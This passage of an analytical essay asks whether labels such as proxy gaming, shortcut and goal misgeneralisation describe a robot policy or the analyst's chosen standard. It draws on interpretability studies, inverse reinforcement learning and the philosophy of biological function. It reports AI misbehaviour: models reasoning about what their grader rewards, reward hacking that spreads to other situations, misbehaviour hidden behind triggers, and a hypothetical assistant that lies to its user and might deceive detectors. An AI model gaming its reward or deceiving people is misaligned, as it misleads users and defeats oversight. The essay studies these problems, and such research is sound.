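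These preferences are properties of the agents, and anyone with the weights could measure them again. But most of these preferences can't be called mistakes. An agent that learned to reach a red cross and now prefers a blue ring to a black diamond hasn't made a mistake, because its reward never ranked rings against diamonds.

### Reading and changing a robot's activations

Researchers can also read or change a policy's activations, the numbers its network's layers compute in turning a camera image into movement. A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations, and steering means changing them while the robot runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered large robot policies through features such as speed and direction, in simulation and on a physical arm.

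Such methods might separate failures that look the same from outside. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged where the bowl is, or it may have closed the gripper too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, approximate each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where b is a constant, each uᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and most of the αᵢ are zero at any moment. They named features after facts such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next", and counted a name only if it still held in new runs. If the closing feature is active while the nearness feature is not, they report an early decision to close.

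To check that the policy acts through a feature, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature's α at a high value. In a policy called OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion features, compared with at most 25% before. In another policy, π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. The method is less reliable for diagnosing failures, and identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a list of concepts that covered too few stages of the task.

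In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task, then used them to replace the network's activations wholesale while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, though the effect was much weaker in two of the other policies. On a physical arm running π0.5, the team moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the recorded spot, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed its hand on nothing.

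Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold coordinates rather than a concept of the task, and that this explains why such policies fail when objects move slightly. They seem right about the recorded activations. Their explanation of ordinary failures needs more support, because without the recording the same policy went to the moved object, so the camera image must still have influenced which coordinates it used. Both cup robots could hold coordinates in their last layers but differ in whether the tray's position affected those coordinates.

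Grant and colleagues also found that a policy can encode information but make little use of it. A probe of each policy's activations identified the kind of instruction it had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of game-playing agents, raises the related concern that the concept a probe is trained to detect may only correlate with the concepts the agent uses to plan. Steering therefore gives better evidence than probing does about what a policy relies on.

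### From a response to an error

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions to two robot policies, for instance by changing "left" to "right". They then restored the activations from the original instruction one layer at a time to see which layers carried the effect. Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions. But Wulff and Cangelosi scored every predicted movement against the demonstration for the original instruction, so a policy would have departed from that demonstration whether it obeyed the altered instruction or was confused by it. They write that their experiments establish whether and where language influences the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly".

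Ahmed and colleagues' method already includes a standard for success, because it learns what failure looks like from runs that the simulator has marked as successes or failures. When the cup robot leaves a cup on the bare table, the method would learn to treat the robot's activations as a sign of success if we marked the runs by the rectangle rule, but as a sign of failure if we marked them by the tray rule.

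All these experiments would give the same results on both teams' cup robots, because the robots have identical weights. The experiments could show that the robot ignores the tray, which is useful for both teams to know, but not whether it is gaming its reward.

### Agents that represent a standard

That argument assumes that the policy knows nothing about the reward program beyond the numbers it received, but some AI systems know more. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, discusses models that learn to predict their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. It calls such a model a reward-seeker if the model aims at the grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. The paper cites evidence that several leading language models, at some point in their training, reasoned explicitly about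 what the grader would score highly, without any special prompt.

If a reward-seeking cup robot could read its reward program, it would leave the cup at A under the rectangle rule when the tray moves, because it would predict that the program will reward that. Under the tray rule, it would take the cup to the tray. The two teams' robots would then behave differently because of a reward that neither has received in that situation. A counterfactual reward doesn't influence an ordinary policy, but it influences a reward-seeker through the prediction. "Proxy gaming" would then describe what makes the robot act, and researchers could test for it by changing the program without changing the room.

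A robot that aims to do what its owner wants might also consult the program, as evidence of the owner's wishes. To distinguish it from a reward-seeker, researchers could tell the robot that the program checks the rectangle but the owner wants the cup in the tray. Only the reward-seeker should then leave the cup at A.

For language models, written reasoning is another source of evidence. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a scheme for classifying a model's private reasoning after a user claims to be one of its graders. The scheme records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test. Separating these is sensible because a model can mention a grader without trying to please it. Even a stated reason may have had little effect on the answer, so changing what the model believes about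 the grader and checking whether its answer changes would give stronger evidence.

An agent can have access to its reward without seeking it. The agent in the spheres environment received its reward as an input but still followed its partner. The CoinRun critic is closer to an internal standard because it was trained to predict reward, and according to its estimates the actor should have stayed at the wall. But the critic was wrong about the coin, and after training the actor chose its moves without using the critic's estimates.

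A reward-seeker can also be wrong about what its program rewards. Suppose the tray team's robot mistakenly believes its program checks the rectangle. It leaves the cup at A and gets no reward. Its aim and prediction match those of the rectangle team's reward-seeker, but by the scoring criterion only the rectangle team's robot is gaming its reward. Someone still has to decide whether to judge by the reward the robot expected or the reward the program would give.

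The same choice arises when an agent is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square, and used a probe to reconstruct its map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Those moves could come from an agent with the right goal and a poor map. But some would fit the map by chance, because there are only four directions and often two of them lead towards the goal. Changing the activations in a single layer also had no effect on the model's moves, so the study has not shown that the model chooses its moves using the map the probe found.

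A system could also know what people wanted and do something else. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, usually in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that Alice prefers video calls, but it still pushes for a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An experiment might detect that this assistant represents the right answer and acts against it, whereas the arm that chose a bag by the camera angle may not have represented the right choice. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for such knowledge inside models and penalising deception, though they warn that a model might learn to deceive those methods too.

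The cup robot's designer had not decided what should happen when the tray moved, so there was no wish for a robot to know. At best, a robot could have predicted what the designer would say when asked.

Permitting an exploit in a model's instructions can also change what the model learns from a reward. Language models that learn to exploit flawed rewards often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations too. Inoculation prompting, a countermeasure introduced in 2025, uses training instructions that permit the exploit or even ask for it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models whose training prompts presented reward hacking as aligned behaviour misbehaved less elsewhere than other reward hackers did, and scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. All the hacking models earned reward for exploits, so the permission probably made the difference. Training a model on documents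 written to teach it the same belief did not protect it, although the model then said much more often that hacking was compatible with aligned behaviour, even under hostile questioning. A model's statements about the standard it accepts are therefore a poor guide to how its training will generalise. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common countermeasures can hide misbehaviour behind triggers in the context, so a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave when a trigger appears.

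## Whether the distinction belongs to the agent or to the analyst

Two cup robots can have identical weights and still deserve different labels, and no experiment on the robots will show which is which. One might conclude that the labels only record how somebody chose to look at the robots. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Each label states a relation between a behaviour and a standard.
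2. Nothing in the agent selects one standard.
3. So the choice among the labels is the analyst's.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because something outside the agent other than an analyst might select the standard. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery have the same paper and ink, but only the genuine one came from the official printer. They differ in their history, and the labels for robot failures might depend on history in the same way.

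### What the labels relate

"Proxy gaming" relates a behaviour to two standards, the training reward and the intended objective. "Shortcut" relates the behaviour to the training distribution and to someone's view of which features of the scene are relevant. "Specification gap" relates a question to what the designers supplied, rather than a behaviour to a standard, so the gap would exist even if the robot never ran.

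With those corrections, the claim that the labels are relational seems right, but they are no less factual for that. Edinburgh is north of London whoever draws the map. The labels are also compatible. Often all three are true of the cup on the bare table, and the analyst only chooses which one to mention, much as people pick one cause out of several.

### Frames for agency and goals

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even calling something an agent depends on a prior choice. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to its circumstances in pursuit of that goal. In their view, checking each of these four conditions requires first making a commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

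For example, the boundary could enclose a robot's whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system counts as adjusting also depends on what we expect it to adjust to. If cups arrive at different spots on the table, the robot that always uses place A adjusts to the cup's position but not to the tray's.

Abel and colleagues' example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. If we describe its goal as setting the room to 20°, it never fails. Similarly, the cup robot achieves its goal every time if we describe the goal as "put the cup at A", and 90% of the time if we describe it as "put the cup in the tray".

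Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some frames predict better than others, and they mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between them. If we say that a working thermostat aims at 20°, we can predict that it will turn up the heating when someone opens a window. If we know that a broken thermostat is stuck, we can already predict everything it does, and attributing a goal to it doesn't improve the prediction.

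Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One possible measure is how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. If a mouse in a maze walks towards some cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts its path well. But so do the goals of getting that particular piece, getting any food, or getting cheese now to eat later. If somebody had bolted the tray down at A, the goals of getting the cheese in the tray and getting the cheese at A would also predict the path well.

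Another way is to look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it can't be read from the weights, though they admit that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. The result is weak evidence that there was no goal to find. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

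Their view is milder than their title suggests. They write that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Anyone who adopts the same framework can check that relation, so it doesn't depend on the individual beholder.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, because the total for any policy π is then

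J(π) = 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0

Every policy is optimal under this reward because all policies score the same. This is true of a robot that always uses A, one that follows the tray, and one that throws the cup away.

The zero reward is a poor explanation because it predicts nothing. An arm with nothing to gain could have any habit, unless we also assume that it picks at random between equally good places. With that assumption and only two places to put the cup, the probability of its choosing A 1,000 times in a row is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

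Experiments can remove other ambiguities. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to observe everything and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly. If these assumptions held for the cup robot, moving the tray would show whether its goal was the tray or place A.

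Real agents aren't optimal, though, and dropping that assumption makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The robot that always uses A could therefore have any of these combinations:

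- a reward for putting the cup at A, and a planner that maximises it
- a reward for putting the cup in the tray, and a planner that assumes the tray never moves
- a reward of zero, and a planner that goes to A whatever the reward is
- a penalty for putting the cup at A, and a planner that always picks the worst option

The same failure can be described as a robot competently pursuing the wrong goal or as a robot badly pursuing the right one. Observing the robot for longer won't show which description is correct, because it would act the same way in both cases.

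Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't help, because absurd combinations like the last two are among the shortest to write as a program. They describe these results as semi-formal, and a program's length depends on the programming language. They conclude that inferring a reward takes normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. They were inferring what humans want from what humans do, but engineers can also look inside a robot. Evidence that its network keeps track of the tray would make some combinations less plausible.

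### Treating a robot as if it had a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical way round this difficulty, the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and see whether this lets us predict what it will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt a version of this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as having that belief lets us predict its behaviour.

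They point out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, hunger and fear are usually safe guesses about desires. With the cup robot, we know only the actions. It might "want" the cup in the tray but "believe" that the tray is still at A, or it might "know" where the tray is and "want" the cup at A.

Shah and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralisation on Dennett's idea. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The system need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. The analyst therefore has some freedom, within limits, in naming the unintended goal. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues required a non-trivial task on which the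 system scored nearly as well as possible. When the agent among the coloured spheres had a misleading partner, "follow the partner" met that requirement, but "visit the spheres in the right order" did not.

Some vagueness will remain, as it does with people. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office and says they have left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether the person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere.

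The agent's behaviour doesn't determine the standard we judge it by. Its internal workings might contain a standard, as in a reward-seeker that predicts what its grader will score highly. But that standard only shows what the agent aims at, and we can still judge the agent by a different one, just as we can judge a burglar by the law rather than by the burglar's plan.

### Three claims to priority

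One standard may still be the right one, and the training reward is a good candidate because it shaped the policy. Philosophers have made a similar point about language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a theory on which the function of a network's weights depends on their role in reducing the training loss, as the function of a biological trait depends on what natural selection favoured. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that a system's task depends on whatever stabilised its dispositions, and looks for that stabilising factor in the training process. If the reward sets the task, the rectangle team's robot performs it perfectly even when it leaves a cup on the bare table.

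A different reason to judge the robot by its designer's intent is that this intent explains why the robot exists. Nobody would have built the arm without wanting cups put somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that an artefact's function may mean what its designer or user intended it to do. It also gives the philosopher Larry Wright's formula, meant to cover both artefacts and organs, that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Judged by the designer's intent, the two teams' robots fail equally often, because both teams wanted the same thing.

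A third candidate is the internal mechanism, since it produces the act. An engineer who discovers that the arm's movement doesn't depend on the tray can predict where the next cup will go, regardless of the reward or the designer's wishes. But the mechanism alone doesn't determine whether the act is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about functions defined by what a part is disposed to do. A part can't lack a disposition that it has, so it can't malfunction in that sense. To call the mechanism a shortcut, the engineer must compare the conditions in which it succeeds with those in which it fails, and that brings in the training distribution.

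Each of these claims is a good answer to a different question. The reward helps explain why the policy learned this movement, the intent explains why anyone built the robot, and the mechanism explains how the arm moved as it did. None of these explanations shows that judging by another standard would be a mistake.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about frogs. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet flicked past it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its visual system is for. On teleological theories, that depends on what natural selection favoured.

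According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents frog food, because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake. Karen Neander holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect nutrition and so can't have been selected for detecting it. On her view, snapping at a pellet isn't a mistake, although a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does make one.

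Jerry Fodor argued that there is no answer to whether the frog's snapping is directed at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that pellets played no part in the circumstances that gave such mechanisms their function. In the cup case, the bolted tray corresponds to the habitat and the moved tray to the pellet.

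Fred Dretske's example was a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. The magnets steer it down into low-oxygen sediment, where it can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium follows it upwards and dies. The magnets have failed if their function is to find places without oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to line up with the local magnetic field.

Dretske suggested that a creature represents a thing itself, rather than just a sign of it, only if it can keep learning new signs of that thing. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, and by then the list of signs is complete. Most robots stop learning at deployment, so their list is complete much earlier.

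The usual reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always make a thumping noise when they pump blood, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection favoured hearts for pumping.

This reply can distinguish the two cup teams. The rectangle team's program calculated every reward from the cup's position relative to the painted rectangle, so the tray contributed no more to earning reward than the thumping of a heart contributes to keeping an animal alive. The other team's program calculated reward from the tray, and the paint played no part. This difference concerns the rewards the programs actually gave, so we don't have to guess about rewards they never gave. On this view, leaving the cup on the bare table is an error for the tray team's robot but not for the rectangle team's, even though the two robots have the same weights. Supporters of teleological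 theories needn't find that odd, since they tend to accept that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their thoughts refer to.

This is probably the best reason to doubt that the choice is entirely the analyst's, but the analyst still has a choice. Millikan and Neander both appeal to the frog's evolutionary history and still disagree, because detecting small, dark, moving things and getting fed both helped the frog's ancestors. Someone who reasoned like Neander could say that training can't have favoured the tray team's robot for responding to the tray's position, because the robot never did respond to it. Leaving the cup at A would then not be an error for that robot either.

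An experiment may not settle the question. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to look at something red, such as the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would readily go to it. Pietroski thinks this would support the view that they are seeking red. Millikan accepts her theory's implication that their inner state represents a place with fewer snorf. The flag would show what attracts the kimu, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but the two philosophers could still disagree about what the inner state represents.

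Artiga believes a principled solution is possible, and counts it against a theory if the theory allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes using an empirical test instead of intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schulte and Neander both think theories like Millikan's fit badly with mainstream scientific explanations of vision. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that one attribution suits everyday explanations and another suits brain science. If so, the frog's history determines what a visual state represents only after someone has specified what they want to explain.

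### Relative without being subjective

A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but it is not a matter of opinion, because anyone with the right instruments will get the same answer for a given frame.

The labels depend partly on the analyst. The robot that always uses A succeeds in all 1,000 runs by the painted-rectangle standard and in 900 by the "cup in tray" standard. An analyst who dislikes the robot can choose the second standard but can't change the 900 to 850. So the argument's conclusion is true if it means that the analyst chooses the standard, but false if it means that the analyst decides whether the robot meets it.

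Some rewards differ only in their units. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the numbers in a reward to the form of a sentence. The numbers get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they express. If the rectangle program gave a reward of 7 for each success instead of 1, it would rank all policies the same way, much as a speed stays the same when we convert it to miles per hour.

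Scores also differ from speeds in how they convert. If we know how fast the train is moving, we can subtract that from any speed relative to the track to get the speed relative to the carriage, but no such formula converts a score on one standard into a score on another. The robot that follows the tray scores 900 by the rectangle and 1,000 by "cup in tray". An arm that always aims for A but drops the cup in a tenth of the runs, wherever the tray is, also scores 900 by the rectangle, but only 810 by "cup in tray".

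The choice of standard can also be a mistake, unlike the choice to measure speed from the track. For example, a team can be wrong to train on the rectangle rule.

The most serious difference is that naming a standard doesn't always identify one. "Relative to the designer's intent" works for the spilled tea, because the designer's wish for a full cup already covered that case. For the moved tray, it is like asking how fast someone is walking relative to a crowd whose members are going in different directions. If the designer hasn't decided how to count any of the 100 runs, the robot's score could be anything from 900 to 1,000, and better recordings won't narrow the range. A later ruling can produce an exact figure, such as 960, but that figure is relative to the ruling rather than to the designer's earlier intent.

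### How low is "low reward"?

Even a definite reward function doesn't determine which scores are bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* finds this gap in the existing definitions of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally and require that the policy receive low reward in the new conditions, but they don't define "low". Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value either, although they report the score of a random agent in two of their examples.

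This hardly matters for the CoinRun agent or the one with the misleading partner, because both clearly did badly. The tray team's robot is a less clear case. It gets the cup into the tray in 900 of 1,000 runs, and whether that is low depends on what we compare it with. The figures here are invented, apart from the first.

| Compared with | Cups in the tray | Is 900 low? |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible policy | 1,000 | Yes |
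| An arm that picks one of ten places at random | 100 | No |
| No robot, and people carry the cups themselves | 950 | Yes, slightly |
| No robot, and the cups stay in the kitchen | 0 | No |

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

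V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Suppose people carrying the cups themselves would get 950 into the tray, and an arrangement unrelated to anyone's wishes would get none there. The robot's 900 satisfies the inequality for η up to about 0.05, so the robot undoes about 5% of the benefit people would otherwise have had. The paper makes a similar point about a robot that knocks over a vase, an outcome that is harmful but hardly catastrophic.

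These values are meant for studying catastrophes, and they would make a poor general definition of "low reward" for goal misgeneralisation. If the cups would otherwise have stayed in the kitchen, the robot is well above the baseline, even though it leaves 100 of them on a bare table. Both values also depend on the designer's preferences, which the paper assumes people could in principle specify given enough time. But the designer may have no settled preference about a moved tray, and in that case the reference values are as uncertain as the robot's score.
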